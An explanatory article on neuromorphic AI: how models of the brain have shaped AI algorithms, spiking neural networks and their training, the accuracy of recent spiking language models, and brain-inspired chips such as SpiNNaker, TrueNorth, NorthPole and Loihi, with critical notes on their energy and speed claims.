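# Neuromorphic AI: building machine intelligence from models of the brain, and why its arrival is hard to date

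## What it means to build AI from models of the brain

Neuromorphic AI uses algorithms or an architecture based on models of how brains work, but does not copy any one brain in full. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. For most of computing's history, the brain was the only known system that could learn, reason and plan across many kinds of problems, so it was an obvious thing to imitate. Researchers have never agreed on how much of the brain to imitate, or on whether imitating it is the quickest way to build a machine with the same abilities.

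Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold it fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to a synapse, a junction where a signal, usually carried by a chemical messenger, moves the next neuron closer to firing or further from it. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, a property called plasticity, and most neuroscientists think that learning depends on it. An artificial neural network is a simplified mathematical model of this arrangement. Each unit multiplies every incoming number x by a weight w, which represents the strength of a synapse, adds up the products and applies a simple function f to the total, so that its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). Training the network means changing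 its weights. The standard method is backpropagation, in which a program compares the network's output with the desired one, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

The artificial neuron began as an attempt to describe the nervous system. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that a neuron is a logic device, either on or off, and that a network of such devices can calculate with true and false statements. A unit that fires only when both of its inputs are on computes "and", while a unit that needs at least one input on computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts kept the connections and the threshold but left out nearly everything else about the cell, including its shape, its chemistry and most of its timing.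 Researchers have been asking ever since how much can be left out of a model that still thinks.

### Four degrees of copying

Approaches to building AI from the brain lie on a continuum, from inferring useful principles to copying brains in detail. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described it this way in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion. It is useful to distinguish four points along this continuum.

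Today's deep networks, which stack units in many layers, are only loosely modeled on the brain, though some borrow more from it than the idea of a weighted connection. The 2018 Stanford essay *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* credits the brain with critical ingredients of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture and build up from simple features to complex ones. But brain science contributed little to later progress. The engineer Carver Mead recounts the turning point in his retrospective *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky's convolutional network won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the next best entry. Krizhevsky achieved this by fitting a large network onto two graphics processors, adding shifted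 and mirrored copies of the pictures to the training set, and trying many variations. He concluded that faster processors and bigger datasets would improve the results further.

A designer can also copy an algorithm. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book on the routes to machine intelligence and their dangers, gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Psychological theories of how animals learn were part of the motivation for studying it, and they inspired a widely used method, temporal-difference learning. The program keeps a prediction V of the reward to come from each situation s. After each step it compares the old prediction with the reward r it has just received plus its prediction for the new situation s′, and corrects the old one by a fraction α of the difference:

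V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here γ is a number, at most 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The rule doesn't model neurons. Its designers drew the procedure largely from theories of animal behaviour rather than from studies of the brain.

Copying a circuit means going into the tissue. The best early example is the silicon retina that Misha Mahowald built, which Mead, in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), explains part by part. In 1868 the physicist Ernst Mach had observed that a point in the visual field looks brighter or darker depending on how its light compares with the average around it, where near neighbours count for more than far ones. Mach wrote this as

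v = u − m(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²)

where u is the intensity of the light, v the sensation of brightness and m a constant. The bracket measures how a point differs from its surroundings. Biologists later traced the computation to a layer just beneath the eye's light receptors, where a sheet of cells with resistive connections spreads each signal sideways. Mahowald laid out the same thing on a chip. Each node of a hexagonal grid has resistors to its six neighbours and a light sensor of its own; the sensor pulls the node's voltage one way and the neighbours pull it another, so the node settles at a weighted local average. The output is the difference between the sensor and the node. That difference is close to zero on an evenly lit patch and large at an edge, and because it is relative, the chip goes on working over an enormous range of brightness.

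Whole brain emulation is at the far end of the range. It is a computer model that reproduces the components and causal dynamics of a whole brain closely enough to behave as the brain does. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices under microscopes, trace the connections with software, attach a mathematical model to each traced cell according to its type, and run the result. Nobody has done this for a human being. Bostrom counts an emulation as successful if it keeps enough of the original brain's working to do intellectual work, even if it doesn't predict exactly what that brain would have done. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) places the simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

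### What each degree copies

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the standard vocabulary for this. Marr (1982) held that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level is how the machine does the computation, which includes a way of writing numbers, such as decimal or binary, and an algorithm, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register,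 even though the two are physically very different.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr wanted the top level to explain why a system needs to compute a particular function, which requires looking outside the system, at its surroundings and its tasks. Readers often leave out this "why", and Bechtel and Shagrir argue that doing so loses much of the point.

Applied to the four degrees of copying, Marr's levels give roughly this:

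| Example | What it computes, and why | By what algorithm | In what material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network | A task the engineers choose | Layered weighted units, loosely after the brain; a learning rule from calculus | Ordinary chips |
| Temporal-difference learning | Future reward, as in theories of animal learning | Close to those theories | Ordinary chips |
| Silicon retina | Contrast with the surroundings, as in the eye | The eye's: subtract a local average | The eye's wiring plan, in silicon |
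| Whole brain emulation | Whatever the brain computes | Whatever the brain uses | A software model of each component |

The silicon retina fits the scheme awkwardly because it copies the wiring of the tissue but is made of a different material. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), fits it better. That version had four levels, including one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms and another for the hardware that realises them. Under this division, Mahowald copied the retina's mechanisms in different hardware.

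The builders of an emulation start from the brain's low-level details, and the higher levels emerge without the builders having to know what they are. This is why Eth says that neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more knowledge of its details. The difference matters for forecasting because forecasters can measure how fast microscopes scan tissue, but they have no comparable measure of how close anyone is to finding a missing concept.

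Marr compared a scientist who looks only at neurons to explain perception with one who looks only at feathers to explain how birds fly. The second scientist needs aerodynamics first, and then the feathers make sense. This seems right as a warning to anyone who hopes to extract principles from anatomy alone, but it doesn't count against emulation, because emulating a brain doesn't require understanding it at that higher level.

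Marr's own work shows the opposite danger. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both were based on the same theory of what the visual system has to compute. Experiments on human perception then indicated that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm, not the first. So we can write a program that does a job the brain does, based on the right theory of that job, and still learn nothing about how the brain does it. The same caution applies to any network that matches people at a task.

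The levels are not entirely independent. Marr pointed out that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has similar numbers of connections and gates. Biological wires are easy to add because they grow individually and in three dimensions. An algorithm that suits this kind of wiring may run badly on a flat chip, and some engineers have concluded that the chip has to change too.

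### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

Mead was one of those engineers. In 1990 he estimated that the brain was about a billion times more efficient than the digital technology of the day. He did not attribute the gap to the individual components, since current rises exponentially with voltage in a nerve membrane and, over many orders of magnitude, in a transistor too. Digital designers reduce this behaviour to ones and zeros, then typically use about 10,000 transistor switchings to rebuild a single operation. Mead proposed using the physics of the device to do the arithmetic. He argued that because silicon can perform the same elementary operations as nerve tissue, engineers should be able to build whole systems on the nervous system's organising principles. He coined the word "neuromorphic" to describe such systems.

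In this sense, "neuromorphic" describes hardware, and most engineers still use it that way. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for instance, contrasts current AI models, which run on binary supercomputers, with neuromorphic systems, which are energy-efficient electrical and photonic networks modelled on biological ones. A neuromorphic chip is a processor laid out like neural tissue, with memory next to computation and signals sent only in response to events.

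In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described neuromorphic AI as AI with "elements cribbed from biology" that does not try to be fully realistic. He considers it a riskier route than designing from first principles. Such a program could run on any computer. Temporal-difference learning, for example, is brain-inspired AI that can run on an office laptop. An engineer could also run an algorithm that owes nothing to neuroscience on a neuromorphic chip. People do confuse brain-inspired AI with neuromorphic hardware. A review of Bostrom's book on the website Fourmilab explains "neuromorphic" systems as ones whose *hardware* operates like the components of human brains.

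Even within Bostrom's sense of the term, it is unclear whether deep learning counts as neuromorphic. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, an entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, reserves the term for AI with most of its functionality copied from the human brain, which excludes deep learning. Eth also excludes it, treating machine learning as the usual starting point for "de novo" AI, the kind that programmers devise from the ground up. But if copying a few elements is enough, deep learning is hard to exclude. Bostrom said in The Conversation that the brain was already known to be a neural network, to learn by reinforcement and to handle perception in a hierarchy, and many current systems have all three properties. Mead observes that the quest for something that "works like the brain" has meant very different things to different people, and thinks that trained networks and low-power silicon,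 which looked unrelated in 1989, are now converging.

Neuromorphic AI has been very successful under the generous definition, but under the strict one nobody has built any that comes near general intelligence. A more useful test is probably whether a finding about brains determined the design. By that test, the layered filters of a convolutional network are partly neuromorphic, while the gains that came from more data and more processors are not. The test also separates two research programmes that people tend to confuse because they share a vocabulary. Researchers on the brain-based route try to reach general AI by finding out how brains work and building machines that work the same way. Those on the machine-learning route try to reach it by training artificial networks at scale, whether or not the networks resemble brains.

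### Possible, but on no known date

The best-known argument that machine intelligence can be built from models of the brain is in the second chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that the existence of intelligent brains strongly supports the view that machine intelligence is feasible. As instruments improve, neuroscience and cognitive psychology should eventually uncover the general principles of brain function. The brain has a limited number of fundamental mechanisms, perhaps very few, so steady progress should in the end find them all. This argument doesn't yield a date, because it is "hard to predict the future rate of discoveries in brain science". On this view, we can say only that the further ahead we look, the likelier it is that someone will have learned enough about the brain.

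The conclusion is modest, and Bostrom had once been more specific. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. One half of the conclusion is also stronger than the other. The feasibility half depends on the premise that a machine can reproduce what matters in a brain. Mead accepted that premise conditionally, holding that electronics can emulate anything the nervous system does "if we understand the principles". Someone who thinks that intelligence depends on the peculiar chemistry of living cells would reject the premise, and would then want to know which part of the chemistry does something that no circuit or program could.

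Even if the brain relies on "a limited number of mechanisms," it follows that "we will find them all" only if neuroscientists keep discovering new ones. The limit doesn't show how quickly they will do so, and because nobody knows the total, nobody can say what fraction they have already found. Bostrom's article in The Conversation suggests that perhaps only "a few more basic principles" are missing. If so, the route could be short, but even a few principles can take a century to discover. Without knowing how much remains, nobody can confidently predict either an early or a late arrival.

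The brain-based route might also work, but only after another route has succeeded. Bostrom gives two precedents. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible and inspired people to attempt it, but the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings. People first mastered combustion, by contrast, by copying naturally occurring fires. In Marr's terms, aeroplane builders took the problem from the bird and solved it with a different mechanism, while early fire-makers reproduced the process itself without a theory of it. In 2014 Bostrom thought it was undecided which of the two machine intelligence would resemble. Progress since then has come mostly from training ever larger neural networks, which looks much more like the aeroplane case, although neurons inspired the first such networks.

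Bostrom had made the same point more briefly in a 2009 essay for the online magazine Edge. He wrote that the ultimate success of biology-inspired approaches "seems more certain" because researchers can progress piece by piece, reverse-engineering the one physical system already known to have general intelligence. He added that an unnatural or hybrid approach might still succeed sooner, which is compatible with his first claim because the approach most likely to succeed can also take the longest.

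## Spiking neural networks and brain-inspired chips

A unit in an ordinary artificial neural network outputs a number, such as 0.36, where a nerve cell would send a train of pulses, or spikes. Spiking neural networks use pulses instead, so the timing of a signal can carry information, and a unit with no signal to send stays silent. The main attraction is energy savings, since a chip designed to take advantage of these silent periods can leave most of its circuits idle. Some researchers also suspect that brains compute with the timing of spikes, in which case a network without timing omits an important part of how brains work.

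### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of these networks use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the cell membrane as a capacitor with a leak:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ a time constant that sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. The first term on the right returns the voltage towards rest and the second drives it away. The equation alone doesn't produce spikes, so modellers add a rule that when V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value, here V_rest.

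Suppose τ is 20 ms, the threshold lies 15 mV above rest, and a steady input would make the voltage settle at 20 mV above rest if nothing interrupted it. Starting from rest, the voltage climbs as

V − V_rest = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

and reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, which gives t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms. Then the voltage resets and the climb starts again, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. Doubling the input shortens the interval to 9.4 ms, or about 106 spikes a second. An input that would settle at 14 mV never produces a spike at all.

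So far this resembles an ordinary unit, whose output also rises with its input. Unlike that unit, the spiking neuron has a memory. If one pulse lifts the voltage by 10 mV and an equal pulse arrives 5 ms later, 7.8 mV of the first remains, so the total passes the 15 mV threshold and the neuron fires. If the second pulse arrives 100 ms later, almost nothing remains of the first and the neuron does not fire.

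The model ignores the cell's shape and the separate flows of ions through its membrane. More faithful equations exist, but they cost far too much to compute for a large network, and neuroscientists have found the simple one good enough to use in models of a whole fly brain. On a computer, time moves in steps. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, a project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build spiking language models, give one common form:

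v(t+1) = λ v(t) − V_th s(t) + x(t+1)

where v is the voltage measured from rest, x the input, V_th the threshold and s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. The factor λ does the leaking. For a time constant of 20 ms and steps of 1 ms it is about 0.95. This version subtracts the threshold after a spike instead of setting the voltage to zero, so any excess carries over.

### Training through a spike

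Backpropagation depends on knowing how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. If the neuron described above is 10 mV over rest, raising its voltage by 0.1 mV doesn't make it spike, so the derivative of its output with respect to voltage is zero. The derivative is also zero above the threshold, because a higher voltage doesn't make the spike larger, and it is infinite exactly at the threshold. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives together from layer to layer, so the error signal vanishes almost everywhere. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021), a tutorial, describes this as the dead neuron problem.

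One way around this is to use the real step when the network computes its answer, but replace the step's derivative with the slope of a smooth curve when the training program works backwards. *Learning Spiking Neural Network from Easy to Hard task* (2023) gives the forward calculation as y = θ(x), where θ is the step and x is the distance from threshold, and the backward one as dy/dx = φ′(x), where φ is the smooth curve. A typical slope is 1/(1 + |x|)². With x in millivolts, a neuron 1 mV short of firing passes back a quarter of the error signal, and one 9 mV short passes back a hundredth. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) is the standard introduction to the method.

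Surrogate gradients let the error pass back through silent neurons, but learning still requires spikes. Each weight changes in proportion to the signal it carried, so a connection from a neuron that never fired gets no update. The method's theoretical justification is also limited. According to *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), it has a sound basis when neurons fire at random with a probability that depends on their voltage, because the surrogate slope is then the slope of that probability. In general, though, surrogate gradients aren't the gradients of any smoothed error function, so the method can't be justified as gradient descent on one.

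The other main method, conversion, avoids the problem by training an ordinary network first. An engineer then replaces each unit with a spiking neuron whose firing represents the original unit's activation. The simplest code uses the firing rate, so a neuron represents 0.36 by firing in 36 steps out of 100. This is easy to build but wasteful, because more precise numbers need longer windows and every spike uses energy. Other codes need fewer spikes. Pan and colleagues turn each activation into a whole number and can then send its binary digits, so that 5, which is 101 in binary, takes two spikes in three steps instead of five spikes in a row.

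Encoding values in the timing of spikes takes even fewer spikes. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) let each neuron fire at most once per time window and read the number from when it fires. A spike before an agreed reference time represents a positive value, and a later one represents a negative value. Layers that only multiply and add match those of an ordinary network exactly, provided the values fit within the range the window can represent. Other operations need workarounds. For example, language models use 1/√x to rescale their activations, and Zhao and colleagues approximate it by inserting a small fixed network of 512 neurons each time. They designed the language model around this timing code and trained it from the start, because converting an already trained model tends to add errors.

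Both methods rely on backpropagation. Some chips support learning rules closer to what synapses may do, but those rules haven't produced the accuracies reported below.

### How close the accuracy comes

Spiking networks are now nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at classifying images. In 2025, a spiking transformer from Man Yao and colleagues reached 86.2% accuracy on its first guess on ImageNet, the image-classification test that Krizhevsky's network won in 2012. The best ordinary networks, trained on far more images, had reached about 91%.

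Language has been harder for spiking networks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. SpikeBERT, a 2023 spiking version of the language model BERT, scored 59.7% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) described this as nearly 20% below competitive models and attributed the gap to a design borrowed from vision. Zhao and colleagues have since narrowed the gap with a base-size model that averages 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 84.0 for ordinary BERT.

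In a larger experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a spiking version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It averaged 49.5 on commonsense questions, against 51.6 for the ordinary GPT-2, but did much worse on two other tests. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 26.6, against 20.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing among, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word when the clue may be far back in the text, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.4%. Zhao and colleagues think that small rounding errors in spike times build up over a long context. Short multiple-choice answers differ enough in likelihood that these errors don't change which one the model picks, but the errors often make it miss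 a single word that depends on one distant clue.

The SpikingBrain project made the largest spiking language models by converting ordinary ones. Its builders took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation, and trained the result further on about 150 billion tokens. They also made a 76-billion-parameter version by copying parts of the same model into "experts", only a few of which process any given token. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeated the conversion on a newer model with less than a tenth of the extra training. The scores below marked MMLU come from a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

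| Model | Parameters | Training | Score | Ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B plus about 150 billion tokens | MMLU 65.84 | 74.21 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion, 12 billion active | Qwen2.5-7B plus about 160 billion tokens | MMLU 73.58 | 75.31 |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | Qwen3-4B plus 14 billion tokens | MMLU 68.99 | 73.09 |
| One-spike GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | From scratch | Perplexity 26.6 | 20.4 |
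| NeuronSpark | 1.1 billion | From scratch, 2.1 billion tokens | Eight-task average 40.0 | 42.0 |

The SpikingBrain scores in the table are for versions that compute with ordinary numbers, not spikes. Adding the spike code lowers the 2025 models' scores by about 2% and the 2026 model's by about 0.7%. Most of these models' knowledge comes from Qwen, and the 76-billion-parameter version scores slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model it was built from. The 2026 model also lost much of its parent model's ability in hard mathematics. Its reasoning version solved 33% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, or 47% after extra training from a stronger Qwen model, while the comparable Qwen model solved 77%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of equally hard problems in the training data, which is plausible but untested.

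It is debatable how much spiking remains in these models. To make training practical on graphics processors, Pan and colleagues removed the neuron's leak and collapsed its time steps into one. Their "spike train" is therefore a whole number sent one binary digit at a time, which conventional chip designers know as bit-serial arithmetic. Several earlier models were also hybrids. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) lists SpikeLM and SpikeLLM as keeping ordinary attention and activations in some layers.

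Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept more of the biological neuron in *NeuronSpark* and did not start from a trained model. In their early runs, a fixed firing threshold repeatedly caused neurons either to fire at nearly every token and carry no information, or to fire almost never and stop learning. They solved this by letting each token adjust the neuron's leak, gain and threshold. The layers still pass on the continuous voltage left after a spike, as well as the spikes themselves.

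Tang and colleagues report that NeuronSpark, a spiking model trained on 2.1 billion tokens, retains 95.2% of the score of Pythia-1B, an ordinary model trained on 300 billion. This percentage makes the two models look closer than they are, because all eight tasks are multiple-choice and random guessing would average about 34. NeuronSpark scores 5.6 points above that and Pythia 7.6, so the spiking model has about three quarters of the ordinary one's advantage over guessing. That is still a respectable result for so little training. NeuronSpark also beat a snapshot of Pythia taken at 2.1 billion tokens, which scored 33.2, but a snapshot from the first 1% of a long training run is a weak baseline.

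### Inside a neuromorphic chip

In a conventional computer, the processor and memory are separate, and moving a number between them often takes more energy than doing arithmetic on it. A neuromorphic chip instead has many small cores, each with its own memory for the neurons it implements.

Processing begins when a packet reaches a core. In the simplest designs, the packet holds only the address of the neuron that fired, a convention that goes back to Mead's laboratory, and its arrival time indicates when the neuron fired. The core looks up the address in its local memory to find which of its own neurons the sender connects to, and with what weights. It then adds each weight to the stored voltage of the corresponding neuron. Suppose a neuron was 12 mV above rest 10 ms ago. Leakage has since reduced this to 7.3 mV, and a weight worth 8 mV raises it to 15.3 mV, just past the threshold of 15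 mV. The core resets the voltage and issues a packet with this neuron's address. A router looks up the destinations in a table and sends a copy of the packet to every core that holds one of the neuron's targets, where the cycle starts again. Many real chips instead apply the leak to all neurons at regular intervals, often every millisecond, so they are never entirely idle.

The energy saved depends on how many events occur and how much energy each one uses. If a fraction p of the possible signals occur, and handling one event uses c times as much energy as the corresponding step in a dense calculation, the chip saves energy when p × c is below 1. A sensor in a quiet room may produce events 1% of the time, so the chip saves energy as long as an event uses less than a hundred times as much as a dense step. SpikingBrain2.0's spike slots are active 35.7% of the time, which lowers that limit to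 2.8 times. In Zhao and colleagues' BERT, the average neuron fires 0.8 times per input, less than in other spiking versions of BERT (1.2 and 3.2), but this still means that most neurons fire on every input.

Energy estimates that count spikes are therefore doubtful, and almost all the estimates published for language models are of this kind. Pan and colleagues calculated in 2025 that their scheme saves 97.7% of the energy. They multiplied an average of 1.13 spikes per activation by 0.03 picojoules per addition and compared the result, 0.034 picojoules, with 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Compared with 8-bit arithmetic, which ordinary models often use, the saving is 85.2%. These calculations use published energy figures for single arithmetic operations, and Pan and colleagues say that their estimate assumes idealised hardware. Zhao and colleagues, who also estimate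 energy by counting spikes, say that such a count omits the energy used to store the weights, move data between cores and to outside memory, and run the timing circuits. They add that on digital chips these can account for most of the energy used.

For SpikingBrain2.0, Pan and colleagues simulated a circuit that drew 317 milliwatts at 500 MHz, compared with 593 for an 8-bit multiplier array of their own design, and took up less than a third of the area. But the circuit takes in numbers digit by digit, so it needs several clock cycles for each one. The energy saved per answer could therefore be smaller than the saving in power, or there could be no saving at all. Tang and colleagues ran their design on a physical reprogrammable chip, where it produced a token about every 12 seconds, 3.4 times as fast as a transformer on the same hardware with a two-token prompt. Their energy saving of 90.1%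 against a transformer comes from simulation.

### The machines and their yardsticks

Engineers have built neuromorphic machines for quite different purposes, and a shared label invites comparisons that make no sense.

| Machine | Neurons | Power | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpiNNaker (2018) | Up to a billion, by design | Up to about 100 kW | Simulating brain tissue in real time |
| SpiNNaker 2 (Sandia, 2025) | About 175 million | Design aim: ten times SpiNNaker's capacity at similar power | Brain simulation, mixed networks |
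| TrueNorth (2014) | 1 million | 63 mW on video | Spotting objects in video |
| NorthPole (2023) | None; 256 cores | About 42 W a card on a language model | Running trained networks |
| Loihi 2 (2021) | Up to 1 million | Around 1 W | Research on spiking algorithms |
| Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | Up to 2,600 W | The same, at scale |
| Peking University chip (2026) | Not a neuron simulator | 12 to 25 times below rival specialised chips | Mapping brain surfaces from scans |

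SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, has a million small processors of the kind found in old mobile phones, connected by a network designed to carry spikes. It was built to be flexible, so each neuron is software that scientists can rewrite. Its speed is judged against the brain's. In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues used it to run a model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. The model ran 20 times slower than real time and used about as much energy per synaptic event as it did on a conventional computing cluster. A year later Oliver Rhodes and colleagues reached real time by dividing the work differently among the processors. A machine with a neuromorphic layout can therefore have no energy advantage until someone finds the right way to program it. SpiNNaker 2, developed with Dresden's technical university, puts 152 newer processors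 on each chip and adds circuits for ordinary neural networks. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States installed the SpiNNaker 2 system in the table.

IBM took the opposite approach with TrueNorth, whose neurons are fixed in hardware. Its designers ran a network on the chip that detected people and vehicles in video at 30 frames a second, using 63 milliwatts. They also reported that TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy per event than a general-purpose processor simulating its spiking network. Nobody would run that simulation to detect pedestrians on a conventional computer, and a comparison with the best conventional method would have shown a much smaller advantage.

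IBM's next project, a chip called NorthPole, is probably the most informative case in the field. Dharmendra Modha led its design, as he had led TrueNorth's, but NorthPole doesn't use spikes. It runs ordinary neural networks with 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers and keeps one idea from the brain, which is to place memory next to computation. When running ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, NorthPole processed 25 times as many frames per joule in IBM's measurements as a graphics processor made with similar manufacturing technology. This is a fair comparison of the designs but is less useful to buyers, who could by then get newer graphics processors. In a later, more demanding test, IBM compared NorthPole with graphics processors made by newer processes. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 672 watts in total. At the fastest response time that any of the graphics processors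 achieved, NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per second per watt. Graphics processors are least efficient in that setting because they save energy by answering many users together, which slows each answer.

Intel's Loihi 2 is closer to biology. Users can program its neurons, its synapses can learn on the chip, and its spikes can carry a number as well as an address. Hala Point, also at Sandia, holds 1,152 of the chips in a box about the size of a microwave oven. Intel says that it can run its full 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, but this compares only the speed of simple model neurons with that of biological ones, not what the neurons accomplish. Intel's efficiency figure, 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, came from a network fed with random noise, with 90% of its connections removed and 10% of its neurons active, so it shows what the machine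 can do under favourable conditions rather than how it performs on a task.

The most publicised chip of 2026 came from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) mentions the brain chiefly because the chip reconstructs the folded surface of one from a medical scan, not because the chip is an artificial brain. It uses memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through them. The current through a memristor equals the applied voltage times the stored conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so a grid of memristors performs the multiplications and additions of a neural network inside the memory. The conductance also drifts over time, which is normally a nuisance, but the designers control the drift and use it to help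 solve the equations that gradually deform a simple surface into the shape of the cortex.

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), published in *Science*, reports that one iteration of the calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds. The comparison with the human brain's speed seems to rest on that figure being below 10 milliseconds. The design was 3.8 to 36 times faster than other specialised chips. It was also 50 to 478 times faster on the whole task than Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor introduced in 2020, though this figure combines hardware measurements with simulations. The A100 comparison concerns speed, not energy. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports that computing a complete surface takes less than half a second, which would be valuable to a surgeon during an operation but has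 no bearing on whether the chip could think.

### Where such chips win

In 2021, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel surveyed several years of results on the company's first Loihi chip. They found modest benefits, if any, for conventional feed-forward networks converted to spikes. They found gains of orders of magnitude when the network had feedback loops, it used precise spike times and its neurons rarely fired.

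Those conditions apply to a sensor that must react immediately but usually has nothing to react to. An event camera, a descendant of Mahowald's silicon retina, reports a pixel only when its brightness changes, so its output is already a stream of spikes that a neuromorphic chip can process as they arrive. A graphics processor would have to collect the events into frames, most of which would be nearly empty. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, from August 2026, describes another example, a chip modelled on the cerebellum that ignores routine input and responds to surprises. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it flagged irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat, twice as fast as conventional AI systems. A heart monitor runs all day on a small battery, and most beats are normal, so low power matters more than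 the ability to run a large model.

Graphics processors outperform brain-inspired chips when most values are nonzero and many inputs are processed together. They fetch a weight once and use it for hundreds of inputs, while an event-driven core fetches it again for each event. Graphics processors can also hold larger models. Brain-inspired chips place memory beside the computing circuits, where space is limited, and NorthPole has only 224 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 35 gigabytes, which would take more than 150 NorthPoles but fits on a single high-end graphics card. Training is even harder to move to brain-inspired chips, because backpropagation has to store every layer's activity and send precise errors back through each layer.

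Recent work suggests that the boundary could shift. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2, using a design that avoids large matrix multiplications. In preliminary results, it had up to three times the throughput of transformers on a small graphics processor for portable devices, and used half the energy. The gain is much less than a thousandfold, but the comparison is with a sensible alternative.

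SpikingBrain's speed-ups shouldn't be credited to spiking. They come from a form of attention that needs less computation because it doesn't compare every token with every other. Pan and colleagues ran SpikingBrain2.0, the 2026 model, on 32 Nvidia H100s and found that it began its answer 10.1 times sooner than Qwen3-4B on an input of 4 million tokens. The 2025 model's reported speed-up of more than 100 times is an extrapolation, since Qwen2.5 was hard to test at 4 million tokens. The measured speed-up at 1 million tokens was 26.5 times. SpikingBrain2.0 can be slower than Qwen on shorter inputs. In one test on 128,000 tokens, it took 9 milliseconds for each further token, while Qwen took 6.3.

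The field has been slow to agree on standard benchmarks. In *NeuroBench*, Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023) drew up common tests with researchers from many groups. One track scores algorithms independently of hardware, by their accuracy, size and number of operations, and another measures the speed and energy use of complete systems. The abstract of the journal version, *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (2025), still described the field as lacking standardised benchmarks, which makes comparison with conventional methods difficult. The claims above reflect this problem, since each uses a different baseline.

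The *Nature* review *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi et al., 2025) identifies important challenges to making large neuromorphic computers practical, at every level from devices to software. In a release from the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2025), Kudithipudi and 22 colleagues predict a range of hardware suited to different uses rather than a single winning design. That seems right, and it is a more modest prospect than replacing the graphics processor. SpikingBrain2.0 has a version for graphics processors partly because neuromorphic hardware isn't yet widely available.

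### Cheaper computation and general intelligence

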